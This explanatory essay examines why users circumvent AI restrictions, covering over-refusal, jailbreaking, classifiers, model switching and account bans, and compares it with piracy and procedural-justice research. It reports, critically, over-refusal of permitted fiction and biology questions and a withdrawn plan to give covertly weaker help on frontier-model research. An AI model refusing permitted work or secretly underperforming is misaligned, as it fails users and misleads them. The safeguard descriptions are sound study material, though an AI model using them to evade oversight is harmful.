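# Why People Try to Get Around AI Restrictions: Perceived Legitimacy, Over-Refusal and Jailbreaking

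## What AI restrictions are and what makes a rule seem legitimate

AI restrictions are limits that companies place on what their models will do, whether through training, filters, usage policies or control over accounts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, includes limits on subjects ranging from biological weapons to song lyrics. A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request. Many users accept refusals, but others look for a way around them. The best-known way is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation meant to make a model produce what its restrictions forbid.

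Most refusals have nothing to do with weapons. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for the chapter in which a kidnapper beats his captive, and the model replies that it can't help with violent content. She can now do any of these things:

- accept the answer and write the chapter herself
- rephrase the request, perhaps adding that it is for a novel
- complain, through a feedback button or a formal appeal
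- switch to another provider
- try a jailbreak
- run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so that she can run and alter it herself
- give up on the chapter, or on the tool

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six AI tools. The threads include examples of users rephrasing, appealing, jailbreaking and giving up, and many complaints from people writing horror, fantasy and other fiction. One user had grown wary of an image generator's warnings and wrote, "It's resulted in me just not using it." People who post on Reddit about moderation are not a representative sample of all users, so the threads show that these reactions exist but not how common each one is.

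Circumvention means any deliberate attempt to get restricted output, by jailbreak or by turning to a less restricted model. Rephrasing is a borderline case. A novelist who explains that a scene is fiction is giving true and relevant information, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advises people to edit a blocked message and try again. Someone who falsely claims to be a nurse to get overdose figures is circumventing the restriction. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats such unverifiable claims as a harder problem than jailbreaks when deciding how far to trust users, because a false claim takes almost no effort to make.

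Demand for circumvention is how many people want to get around a restriction and how hard they will try, which is separate from whether they succeed. A better filter can block every attempt and leave demand unchanged, or shift it to another site, provider or model, which is called displacement.

### The layers, and what a user can see of them

The novelist knows that she got a refusal. She usually doesn't know what produced it, and there are several candidates.

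The innermost layer is training, in which the company teaches the model to decline certain requests, so a refusal reads like any other reply. OpenAI distinguishes rules that no user can override from defaults that an instruction or even a hint can change. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing, but no instruction from anyone can lift the ban on sexual content involving minors. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell from the reply which kind of rule she has hit.

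Separate filters, often called classifiers, automatically check what goes into the model and what comes out. A classifier can stop a reply altogether, which the user will notice. It can also trigger what Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls response steering, in which the company changes the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives along with the user's message. A steered reply may just look a little tame, and Anthropic doesn't mention notifying the user. Filter settings can also differ between users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its policies.

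Written usage policies are public but not easy to use. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024 and found the rules scattered across terms of service, help pages and community guidelines. All 14 companies forbade jailbreaking. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, mostly for restricted accounts rather than blocked requests. The companies said little about why they moderate, beyond general remarks about safety. A document about the model does not replace these policies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

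Restrictions also apply at the account level, through warnings, suspensions and bans. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The rate of roughly one reversal for every 35 appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the review seldom corrects a wrong one, and the counts alone don't show which. Accounts can also be banned for reasons unrelated to what people asked for, such as being opened from an unsupported country, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

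In the newest layer, when a classifier flags a message to one of Anthropic's highly capable Fable models, a weaker Opus model with less dangerous abilities usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app then notifies the user of the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no substitute answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

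When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also restricted requests for help with building frontier language models, but it planned for Claude to give less effective help with these without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage describing this plan from the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Within days, after what Willison called "a huge outcry" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company apologized and promised a visible switch to a weaker model.

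Companies can also change their rules without announcing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusals were rare overall, between 1.2% and 3.9%. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. An outside audit can detect such shifts, whereas a single user would notice only that a request that worked last month now fails.

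### A mistaken refusal or a rule the user rejects

By the companies' own standards, refusing the novelist was probably a mistake. OpenAI allows even extreme gore where an artistic context makes it appropriate. Anthropic lists refusing to engage with fiction among the signs of an overcautious model, and it lets businesses that build on Claude switch on depictions of violence for fiction writing. Refusing a request that the provider's own rules allow is called over-refusal, or mistaken refusal.

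Now give her a different chapter, an explicit sex scene between two adults. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, the right response to a plain request for a steamy story was a non-explicit one. If she gets that, the model has done what OpenAI intended, and her quarrel is with the rule. (OpenAI noted in the same document that it was exploring ways to allow erotica for adults, so the company didn't regard the rule as settled either.)

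She may be equally frustrated in both cases, but they need very different remedies. For the beating scene, the company should fix the model or filter so that it follows the rule. A more accurate filter wouldn't help her with the sex scene, because it would more reliably enforce the rule she dislikes. The company could help by changing the rule, explaining it better, or offering verified access, which means fewer restrictions for users who prove who they are or why they need the output. A company that treats both complaints as "too many refusals" can spend months fixing the wrong problem.

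The line blurs when a provider deliberately blocks harmless requests because it can't yet reliably separate them from harmful ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very likely benign content that the classifier blocks anyway. Someone who asked Fable about a blood test and was switched to a weaker model had asked for nothing objectionable, but the filter had worked as designed. It seems best to count such cases as over-refusals, as Anthropic does when it calls them false positives, even though they result from a deliberate choice. Better engineering can still shrink the margin. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related switches in its own tests. Professional virologists gained little from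 this, because the rule itself covers their work.

### Four judgments behind perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is a person's belief that a rule and whoever makes it deserve to be followed. This belief is easier to analyze as four separate judgments, since a user can be satisfied on one and angry about another.

Whether a rule seems legitimate depends partly on whether it prevents real harm. Users who defend violent fiction tend to compare it with what other media allow. In the threads that Gao and colleagues read, some described their blocked material as "perfectly acceptable on network TV". This kind of comparison is weaker for biology. Anthropic reports that its tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. If that is right, users can't object that they could find the same help in a library.

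A user can agree that a harm is real and still question whether a company has the right to set the rule against it. OpenAI says one of its aims is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. That is candid, and any business does the same, but a user may feel less bound by a rule that protects a company's reputation than by one that protects somebody's life. Anthropic's restriction on building frontier models is a clearer example. The company's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development, but it also pointed out, in the passage Willison quoted, that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. A developer at a rival firm could reasonably wonder which concern came first. Making the restriction visible did not resolve this. Willison welcomed the disclosure but still wanted the whole category of refusals removed.

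Users can often judge whether the company applied a rule correctly, which is a narrower question than whether it had the authority to make the rule. One person in the Reddit threads could not ask for a portrait using the word "headshot". Another got a picture of Nightwing and Starfire getting married but not one of Batman and Catwoman. Errors like these can also affect how users judge the company's authority. One user who found some celebrities' names blocked and others allowed concluded that the developers' own bias was the reason.

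The last factor is respect, which depends on whether users get a reason or a stock phrase, whether the reply implies that they were up to something, and whether they can reach anyone. One person waited five months to recover an OpenAI account. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid lecturing and assuming bad intent, and to tell people what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. But the company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything, including those in biology, so a biology student whose harmless question is blocked by mistake still pays. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and apply to the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

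The last two judgments are largely about what researchers call procedural fairness. This means that an authority applies a rule consistently, gives reasons, treats people with respect and gives them a chance to be heard. A bad rule can still be applied fairly in this sense.

### Seeming legitimate and being justified

All four judgments are beliefs, and beliefs about rules can be wrong in either direction.

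If a vaccine researcher asks Claude for help synthesizing a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse, even if her purpose is probably legitimate. She knows she is honest, so she may well see the refusal as an insult. But Anthropic has to choose one response for everyone who might send the same message, without knowing who is honest. If a single bad actor among them could cause mass death, refusing all of them can be justified no matter how many honest researchers object.

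The opposite error, accepting a rule that has no good reason behind it, is less noticeable. Suppose a man asks a model for the phone number of his mayor's office, and it politely declines, citing the privacy of public figures. He may think the refusal is proper and not question it, but the number is public and nobody gains by hiding it. OpenAI gives almost this exact refusal as an example of what its models should not do.

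The number of people who try to get around a restriction doesn't reliably show whether it is worth keeping. A company could also make its rules seem more legitimate without improving them, just by presenting them in a friendlier way.

### Punishment, defiance and excuses

Legitimacy is only one possible influence on whether people follow a rule. Another is deterrence, the reduction of rule-breaking through the likelihood and severity of punishment. The novelist may think the rule absurd but obey it because she needs to keep her account. Reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that one feels has been taken away, can make the forbidden chapter more attractive than it was before the refusal.

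Neutralization is a justification that lets people break a rule without feeling they did wrong, such as "it's only fiction" or "the company censors everything". It is harder to tell apart from a real judgment about legitimacy, because a person can say either of these sincerely, as the reason for a jailbreak, or use it afterwards as an excuse. Fairer restrictions should reduce jailbreaking if complaints about unfairness are what lead people to do it. If the complaints are mostly excuses, a company could address every one and users could still come up with new ones.

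Research on digital piracy suggests that good legal access and fair terms reduce rule-breaking more than the threat of punishment does. AI refusals may not work the same way, since some restricted AI output is dangerous and a pirated film seldom is. This leaves two questions: whether fewer people try to get around an AI restriction when they see it as legitimate, and which of the four judgments a provider would have to change to bring that about.

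## What piracy research found about price, convenience, fairness and punishment

Digital piracy means copying or using films, music, books, software and other files without the copyright holder's permission. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) opens with two executives who disagreed in 2003 about how to respond to it. Steve Jobs of Apple said, "You'll never stop [piracy]. What you have to do is compete with it." James Gianopulos of Twentieth Century Fox thought competing with free copies was impossible. A common version of Jobs's view is that piracy is a service problem: people pirate when the legal product is missing, awkward or overpriced, and most stop when it improves.

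That claim combines access, price and fairness, and implies that punishment matters less than any of them. Some parts of the claim are much better supported than others.

### What people tell researchers

Most piracy research relies on surveys. *Explaining Digital Piracy* (Eisend, 2019), a meta-analysis, statistically pooled 1,373 results from 174 studies in 36 countries. Its model accounts for 42% to 53% of the variation in people's attitudes to piracy, their intentions and their behavior. The strongest explanation was reinforcement, broadly the idea that people repeat behavior that has been rewarded. Eisend's practical advice only partly fits the service claim. Eisend recommends that companies offer good content on easy-to-use legal sites, but also that they obstruct pirate sites to break the habit, and advises against simply making more legal copies available.

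For single drivers, Lowry, Zhang and Wu (2016), in *Nature or Nurture?*, give a fuller set of figures, from 257 studies with 126,622 participants.

| What the surveys measured | Correlation with piracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-control | 0.48 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Belief that one is able to pirate | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Expected rewards | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Neutralization | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
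| Social influence in favor of piracy | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.29 |
| Social influence against piracy | −0.25 | −0.33 to −0.17 |
| Perceived sanctions | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.10 |
| Perceived risk | −0.15 | −0.20 to −0.11 |
| Moral objection to piracy | −0.13 | −0.20 to −0.06 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things don't rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, which is about 7% for expected rewards and piracy and about 3% for perceived sanctions and piracy. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The table has no row for price. The closest factor in the analysis is income, which had no reliable correlation with piracy.

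Lowry and colleagues conclude that the effect of rewards is "an order of magnitude higher" than that of risks and sanctions, but their figures don't support this. The correlation for rewards (0.27) is only about one and a half times the size of the correlation for risks and sanctions (-0.18), and the two intervals overlap when the sign is ignored. These surveys therefore can't firmly establish that rewards matter more than punishment. "Rewards" also covers saving money, enjoying the music, the thrill of getting away with it and revenge on record labels. The data did not allow these to be separated, so a high figure for rewards is not evidence about the quality of legal services in particular.

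Results also vary widely between the studies behind these averages. For every driver in the table, about 97% or more of the spread between studies reflects real differences in the effect rather than chance. Some of this variation comes from how researchers ask. Questions about specific sanctions, such as how likely or how severe a penalty is, produced a correlation of −0.21, while general questions about sanctions produced no reliable correlation. Studies that asked people to respond to a hypothetical situation found a correlation of −0.37 for sanctions, about double the overall figure. The same kind of study found a correlation of 0.95 for low self-control, which is too high to believe, and Lowry and colleagues see little reason to keep using such scenarios.

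Of the drivers in the table, morality has the weakest association with piracy, well below neutralization, which is people's readiness to justify pirating. But there is some evidence that the harm people see in piracy matters. *Digital piracy through the lens of moral intensity and risk perception* (2026) surveyed 625 adults in the United States and 514 in Slovenia, and found that those who thought piracy had worse consequences for society pirated less. *Morality Effects and Consumer Responses to Counterfeit and Pirated Products*, a meta-analysis of 788 effect sizes, found that the influence of morality depends on people's social and institutional surroundings, so a single average for it probably means little.

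### The gap between intending and doing

Surveys of this kind usually measure attitudes and piracy at the same time, so they can't show whether people thought piracy was fine before they started or came to think so afterwards. *Why do people file share unlawfully?* (Fleming, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 33 studies with 13,267 participants and found only one exception, published in 2012. That study used software to record what students in dormitories downloaded, and it was also the only one that compared people's intentions with what they did afterwards.

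Fleming and colleagues then ran their own survey in the United Kingdom. They asked people about their views and intentions, and two months later asked what they had downloaded. In all, 737 people answered both rounds about e-books and 658 about music.

| | Intention (e-books) | Later behavior (e-books) | Intention (music) | Later behavior (music) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable attitude | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
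| Social norms | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Belief that one is able to pirate | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Intention | – | 0.27 | – | 0.42 |

Every correlation is weaker for behavior than for intention. For e-books, attitude was the best predictor of intentions but a poor predictor of behavior, which social norms predicted better. Intention itself predicted behavior only moderately well, though it did better for music, which people had more practice downloading. One reason may be that few people pirated anything. In the e-book group, 87% reported no unlawful downloads in the two months, as did 82% of the music group. The behavior data are also self-reported.

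So a survey showing that some factor strongly predicts the *intention* to pirate should count for much less than a measured change in downloads. Better evidence comes from studies that tracked downloads, site visits or sales when access, prices or laws changed.

### Convenience and access

In 2007, NBC disagreed with Apple over pricing, and its shows disappeared from the iTunes store on December 1. Danaher and colleagues tracked downloads through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers, in the two weeks before and after. They compared NBC's shows with those of ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, to separate the effect of the removal from other events that month.

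Piracy of NBC's shows rose by 11.4% relative to the others, or about 48,000 extra downloads a day. That was roughly twice the number of NBC episodes iTunes had been selling, so the increase was too large to come only from customers replacing each purchase with a pirated copy. Danaher and colleagues' explanation is that starting to pirate is the hard part, perhaps because people have to learn to use BitTorrent or feel uncomfortable doing something wrong for the first time. After that, pirating another episode is easy and free, so people take more than they used to buy.

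The shows returned to iTunes in September 2008. Piracy then fell by less than it had risen, and the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The start of a new television season makes this comparison harder to interpret, but the result is consistent with people continuing to pirate once they had learned how.

Danaher, Smith and Telang go further and write that legal digital availability "clearly reduces the demand for piracy". MESA's *HITS Keynote STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016) lists supporting examples: an 18% fall in piracy after ABC put shows on the streaming site Hulu in 2009, and a 6.5% fall when a film studio released older movies on iTunes in 2012. These are natural experiments, though, in which a company chose what to release and when.

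*The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2021) reports a stricter test. The researchers worked with a telecommunications company that gave ten premium film and television channels, for which it normally charged about $13 a month, to randomly chosen households that had used BitTorrent. The households had the channels free for 45 days and could watch anything broadcast in the previous week whenever they liked, so the gift was close to a free streaming subscription.

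On average, the gift did not affect whether a household used BitTorrent. The households watched 4.6% more television and downloaded 4.2% less from the internet, so they did use the channels, but most also kept pirating.

The economics behind this result are fairly simple. Suppose a household already knows how to pirate, and compares three costs for each film it watches:

- *p*, the price of renting exactly the film it wants
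- *m*, the disappointment of settling for something in a subscription catalog
- *c*, the nuisance, guilt and legal risk of pirating it

The household picks whichever is lowest. A free subscription removes the fee but doesn't change *m*, so it works only if *m* is smaller than *c*. For an experienced pirate, *c* may be close to zero, in which case the household will still pirate even if the free catalog is good.

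To check this, Godinho de Matos and colleagues estimated each household's tastes and compared them with what the free channels showed. Among households whose tastes were well matched, the probability of using BitTorrent fell by 18% and upload traffic by 45%. This supports the service claim but also limits it, because the probability fell by only roughly 18% even when the service was free and showed what the household wanted. They also estimated that these households would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalog as large as Netflix's in the United States, and that such a catalog would match only about half of their preferences.

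The experiment lasted only six weeks. Everyone in it was already a pirate, so it can't show how many people never start because legal services are good enough. Part of the funding came from a university program that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though the researchers worked without its oversight. Random assignment still makes this the best single test of whether free legal access wins pirates back.

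A catalog's poor match with what a viewer wants matters more when shows are scattered across many services. In *Consuming digital media*, Lukosius and Unni analyzed 882 comments from a large piracy forum on Reddit and found that missing content was one of the reasons people gave for pirating. One person wrote, "We don't even have Hulu in Canada." Another estimated that 95% of the shows they watched never reached their country. Many forum members bought some things and pirated others, and they mentioned convenience, control and wanting to own a file that no company could take away. Forum comments can't show how much piracy rises when another studio moves its shows to its own service.

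Academics behave in much the same way. *Jumping over the paywall* (2022) reports a survey in which more than half of the scholars used pirate collections of papers, most often because they had no legal access to a document. Some used them because they were easier, and others to protest against publishers. Wider access alone would not satisfy either group.

### Price

It is hard to tell whether high prices cause piracy, because popular titles tend to be expensive and also attract more pirates. *Price, Piracy, and Search* uses a tax change to avoid this problem. In January 2019 Ireland cut its sales tax on e-books, and prices there fell by about 14%. The paper compares visits to e-book piracy sites from Ireland with those from a "synthetic" Ireland, a blend of European countries that kept their old tax, weighted so that its earlier figures matched Ireland's.

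Total visits fell by about 5%, well within the range of chance. The data would fit anything from a 25% fall to a 20% rise, so they are weak evidence of a small effect and don't prove there was none.

The effect depended on how people reached the site. About two-thirds of the visits came from people who typed the address directly, and the number of these visits didn't change. The rest came through a search engine or a link, and these fell by 27%, with the drop growing over the following months. This is probably because people who have to search for a pirated book sometimes see the legal price on the way, while people with a favorite pirate site never see it. In an earlier experiment that *Price, Piracy, and Search* cites, people chose the legal option more often when it ranked higher in the search results.

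Belgium and Portugal cut the same tax, but shops there kept the difference, so readers paid as much as before. Piracy visits from those countries showed no reliable change, which makes it less likely that something about the tax reform other than price explains the Irish result.

The 27% figure is only just statistically significant and comes from one country, over seven months. A site visit is also not the same as a download. Still, it agrees with the free television experiment about people who already know where to pirate. For them the alternative costs nothing, and a discount of a dollar or two hardly changes the comparison. (A much deeper price cut might do more, but Ireland can't tell us that.)

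### Fair prices and convenient excuses

Readers can think an e-book's price is unfair even when they can afford it. In May 2015, researchers at the University of Warsaw tried to measure this perception by surveying customers of Publio.pl, the largest online e-book store in Poland, and collected 1,055 complete responses. Customers reported the price they had paid for their most recent work of fiction and three other prices for the same book: what would have been fair, the most they would have paid, and what they would have paid if the store had let them choose. The researchers measured unfairness as the proportional gap between the actual price and each of these three prices.

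About 24% of the customers said they had got an e-book or audiobook from an unauthorized source in the previous three months. The more a customer had overpaid by their own standard, the more likely they were to report this, on all three measures of overpayment.

The researchers considered two mechanisms: reactance against a price that feels like a barrier, and moral licensing, in which a customer who has paid too much for one book feels entitled to take another for free. The counterpart of moral licensing is moral cleansing, in which someone who has pirated a book makes up for it by overpaying for the next. If these mechanisms were at work, the link between overpaying and pirating should have varied with how seriously people took piracy as a moral issue. The estimates were too imprecise to show such a difference, so we can't tell from the survey which mechanism operates, or whether either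 does.

A bigger problem is that the researchers did not vary the prices. The study counts as a field experiment, but they randomly assigned only whether customers had a financial incentive to answer truthfully, and the reported piracy rate was about the same either way. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who regularly gets books for free may come to think that any price is too high, which would produce the same pattern with the cause reversed. Lukosius and Unni nevertheless cite the study as showing that unfair prices influence intentions to pirate and provide a moral license, which is more than it can support.

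In the collected forum comments, pirates often described publishers as greedy corporations that would not miss the money. This could be a sincere complaint or a neutralization. A correlation between such statements and piracy, like the 0.24 in the table above, is consistent with either.

Nearly all of this research concerns whether the *terms* are fair, and procedural fairness hardly appears. Fleming and colleagues' descriptions of their 33 studies mention it by name only once, for a survey of 397 students in Malaysia. Piracy research therefore offers some support for the idea that people resent unfair terms, but almost no evidence on whether they break fewer rules when an authority treats them well.

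### Punishment

The forum members Lukosius and Unni studied knew that their activity was considered illegal but saw no meaningful threat from the law. Fleming and colleagues cite similar survey evidence, in which the perceived benefits of file sharing predicted how much of it people did, but the perceived legal risks did not. On this evidence, enforcement seems almost useless.

Studies of actual enforcement offer more support for deterrence. France's HADOPI law used a "graduated response", in which people caught sharing files received warnings before they faced a penalty. Economists estimate that the law raised digital music sales by 22% to 25% after the public became widely aware of it. The timing suggests that the prospect of getting caught was enough to change some people's behavior. Sharing also declined when the American record industry threatened individual file sharers with lawsuits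 in the summer of 2003, according to two studies that Danaher and colleagues review, although plenty of pirated music remained available.

Other measures targeted the supply of pirated copies. Shutting down Megaupload, a popular file-sharing site, raised digital movie revenue by an estimated 6% to 10%. *Price, Piracy, and Search* cites research that found e-book sales rose by 14% when publishers hired an agent to send takedown notices to piracy sites. Most of the gain came from casual pirates who now had to search harder.

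Blocking a site makes its files harder to reach but doesn't take them offline. Fleming and colleagues discuss a survey conducted after a block on the Pirate Bay, one of the best-known sources of pirated files. In that survey, 21% of people said they had cut down on unlawful downloading, 72% said nothing had changed, and 5% said they downloaded more. Fleming and colleagues point out that a block changes what people can easily do without changing what they want, so experienced downloaders move to another site.

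How long these effects last is much less clear. The Megaupload study followed sales for only 18 weeks. Fleming and colleagues cite Adermon and Liang's research on Sweden's 2009 enforcement law as evidence that legal changes can reduce file sharing "at least temporarily". Godinho de Matos and colleagues review research on measures including HADOPI, the Megaupload shutdown and site blocking in Britain. They conclude that enforcement can reduce piracy and sometimes increases legal consumption in the short term.

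Several of these studies also measured sales, which are an indirect sign of piracy. *Price, Piracy, and Search* states that the vast majority of published papers find that piracy reduces legal consumption. *Friends or foes?*, a tentative meta-analysis, finds no clear effect in the literature as a whole. If the meta-analysis is right, we can't infer a fall in piracy directly from a rise in sales after a new law. Still, a law against file sharing would be unlikely to raise music sales by a fifth or more unless some people had stopped sharing files.

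Enforcement can also be counterproductive. The clearest case is copy protection, the technical locks that stop buyers from copying a file or playing it on another device. These locks mostly inconvenience people who have paid, since pirated copies don't have them. Research that Danaher and colleagues cite argues that copy protection may therefore increase piracy, and a later study found that paid downloads rose when iTunes removed the locks from music.

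Whether warnings backfire is more doubtful. The 5% who downloaded more after the Pirate Bay block may have been reacting against it, as reactance would predict, or their habits may have changed for some other reason. Fleming and colleagues worry that threats of prison and fines of up to $250,000 alienate customers, and they note that people who share more files also tend to buy more. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show how much harm the threats do. In one experiment, however, an educational message from a made-up software company helped to reduce intentions to pirate, although effects on intentions tend to shrink when people have to act. Eisend considers messages about risk more promising than appeals to support the industry.

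### What beats what

Access seems to matter most. Removing legal access increased piracy within two weeks, and adding it reduced piracy in the Hulu and iTunes cases, while the Irish price cut had no detectable effect on total piracy visits. This ranking is tentative because removing a show entirely is a much bigger change than making a book 14% cheaper. Fairness ranks third for now, mainly because none of these studies changed how fair a price was and measured the effect.

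The weak part of the service claim is the idea that enforcement doesn't matter. Fear of punishment has little effect in surveys, but HADOPI and the 2003 lawsuit threats changed behavior, and so did measures that made pirated files harder to find. The 22% to 25% rise in French music sales is at least as impressive as any result for better service, although sales and downloads aren't directly comparable. The evidence suggests that good access works better than vague threats, but not that it works better than enforcement people know about or disabling pirate sites.

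Lower prices and takedown notices both worked mainly on people who still had to look for pirated copies, so a pirate's experience may matter more than either. Experienced pirates ignored the Irish discount, and most households with a history of using BitTorrent kept using it even when the legal alternative was free. Godinho de Matos and colleagues think companies would first have to make piracy more expensive or troublesome for these households. NBC gave some of its customers a reason to learn to pirate, though companies have a better chance with customers who haven't learned yet.

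## Where the comparison with piracy holds and where it fails

Most piracy research examines why people break rules. Legal scholars also study why people follow rules they could break with little risk, and one of their main explanations is legitimacy. If they are right, and if the explanation also applies to software companies, a provider could reduce jailbreaking by giving users reasons to respect its rules. Critics dispute the explanation, and there is very little direct evidence on whether it applies to software companies.

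### Why people keep rules they could break

In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (2009), the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that threats are an expensive way to make people obey. The chance of getting caught deters people much more than the harshness of the punishment, so authorities have to pay for surveillance while offenders try to hide. People who obey an officer on the street often go back to what they were doing once the officer leaves. But people who regard an authority as legitimate feel obliged to follow its rules even when no one is watching.

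Tyler cites the campaign against illegal music downloads as an example of threats that achieved little, but file sharing did decline after the American record industry threatened lawsuits in 2003, which weakens the example. Broader evidence comes from *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015), which describes a survey of Chicago residents. Both the perceived risk of punishment and the legitimacy of the authorities predicted whether people obeyed everyday laws, but legitimacy was the stronger predictor. A later national survey found the same. Tyler and his colleagues accept that deterrence works when punishment is swift and certain, but argue that authorities seldom have the resources to keep it that way.

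They also suggest that legitimacy should matter most when people's own morals don't stop them from breaking a rule. People avoid murder because they think it is wrong, whatever they think of the police. Many see nothing wrong with downloading a song, but respect for the law might still stop them. Many AI restrictions, including the one on the novelist's sex scene, are more like the rule against downloading songs than the one against murder.

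The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13, 2017) that his evidence can't support his conclusion. They agreed that people who feel the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law. But they said no one had shown that changing how the police treat people changes their view of the police or their obedience to the law. The cause could run the other way, for instance, if people who already respect the police judge the same traffic stop more kindly. Tyler replied that research on policing was thin, but that experiments in social psychology and management made his theory plausible enough to act on. Nagin and Telep answered that he had largely conceded their point.

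In a later essay, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) go further, arguing that people form their views of the law over a lifetime, from family, neighborhood and history, so one or two polite encounters with an officer are unlikely to change them. It isn't obvious how this applies to AI companies. Users did not grow up with chatbots, so their opinions about chatbot rules may be easier to change, but they may already have a settled opinion of technology companies in general.

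Other researchers share the doubts about causation. *The limits of procedural justice* finds little evidence that deliberate efforts to treat people fairly make them much more cooperative. Experiments in which people read about an imaginary police stop don't easily settle the question either. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* points out that researchers have to check that the story affected readers only in the way the theory says it should.

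*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with 28 officers on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose half of the officers for 40 hours of training in procedural fairness. Over nine months, observers who didn't know which officers had been trained rated the trained officers as fairer. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and residents of their streets were less likely to say that police harassed people. Recorded crime on those streets was 14% lower than on the comparison streets.

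But fair treatment seems to have reduced crime without changing residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police, which was supposed to connect the two. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings don't support Tyler's model. However, other officers still did roughly 40% to 50% of the policing on those streets, which may have diluted any effect on opinion, and calls from residents reporting crime didn't reliably fall. If the result holds up, a company might reduce circumvention by refusing more respectfully, even if its users' opinion of the company doesn't improve.

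### Rule-breakers on Twitter

A social media platform is a closer comparison to an AI company than a police force is, because it too is a private company that enforces rules it wrote. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Twitter had made each of them delete the offending tweet before using the site again. The survey had 10,487 respondents, 5.6% of those who saw the invitation, and the researchers matched their answers to Twitter's records of violations.

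In the next 90 days, 22% of them broke a rule again. Those who thought the process had been fair were less likely to reoffend, but the link was weak. Katsaros and colleagues give the standardized coefficient as −0.05 in one place and −0.07 in another. With either figure, each extra point on the five-point fairness scale is associated with a reoffending rate about two or three percentage points lower. Their full model, which also includes past violations, explains 3% of the variation in reoffending.

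The survey is more informative about what made the process seem fair. Feeling treated with respect correlated most strongly with overall fairness (0.64), even though nobody from Twitter had dealt with these users directly. Understanding why the tweet had to be removed came next (0.61). Agreeing with Twitter's decision mattered less than the procedure did and had no separate link with reoffending. This fits Tyler's view that people can accept a decision they dislike if the authority reaches it fairly.

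The Twitter study doesn't establish that fairness caused anyone to behave better. Nobody varied the procedure at random, and people who were about to behave better anyway may have judged it more forgivingly. Users who cared more about free speech reoffended slightly more often, and those who cared more about feeling safe reoffended less often. These links were about as strong as the one with fairness, and a company can do little to change how much users care about either. Twitter paid for much of the study, and two of the researchers worked for it as part-time advisers.

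The result is also hard to apply to jailbreaks because many of these people hadn't meant to break a rule. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to hurt someone. A quarter either denied that Twitter had rules about behavior or weren't sure, although Twitter had just penalized them under those rules. An explanation can prevent their next violation just by telling them the rule. Someone who sets out to jailbreak a model already knows it won't do what they want, so an explanation would have to change their mind.

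There is also a theoretical reason to expect fair treatment to have less effect online. In Tyler's account, people value respectful treatment partly because it shows that they belong to a group. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2025) found that this sense of shared identity accounts for part of the link between fair treatment and police legitimacy. Katsaros and colleagues doubt that people feel the same tie to a platform. People may feel even less of a tie to a chatbot, since there are no other users in the conversation.

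### Obeying a rule from ChatGPT

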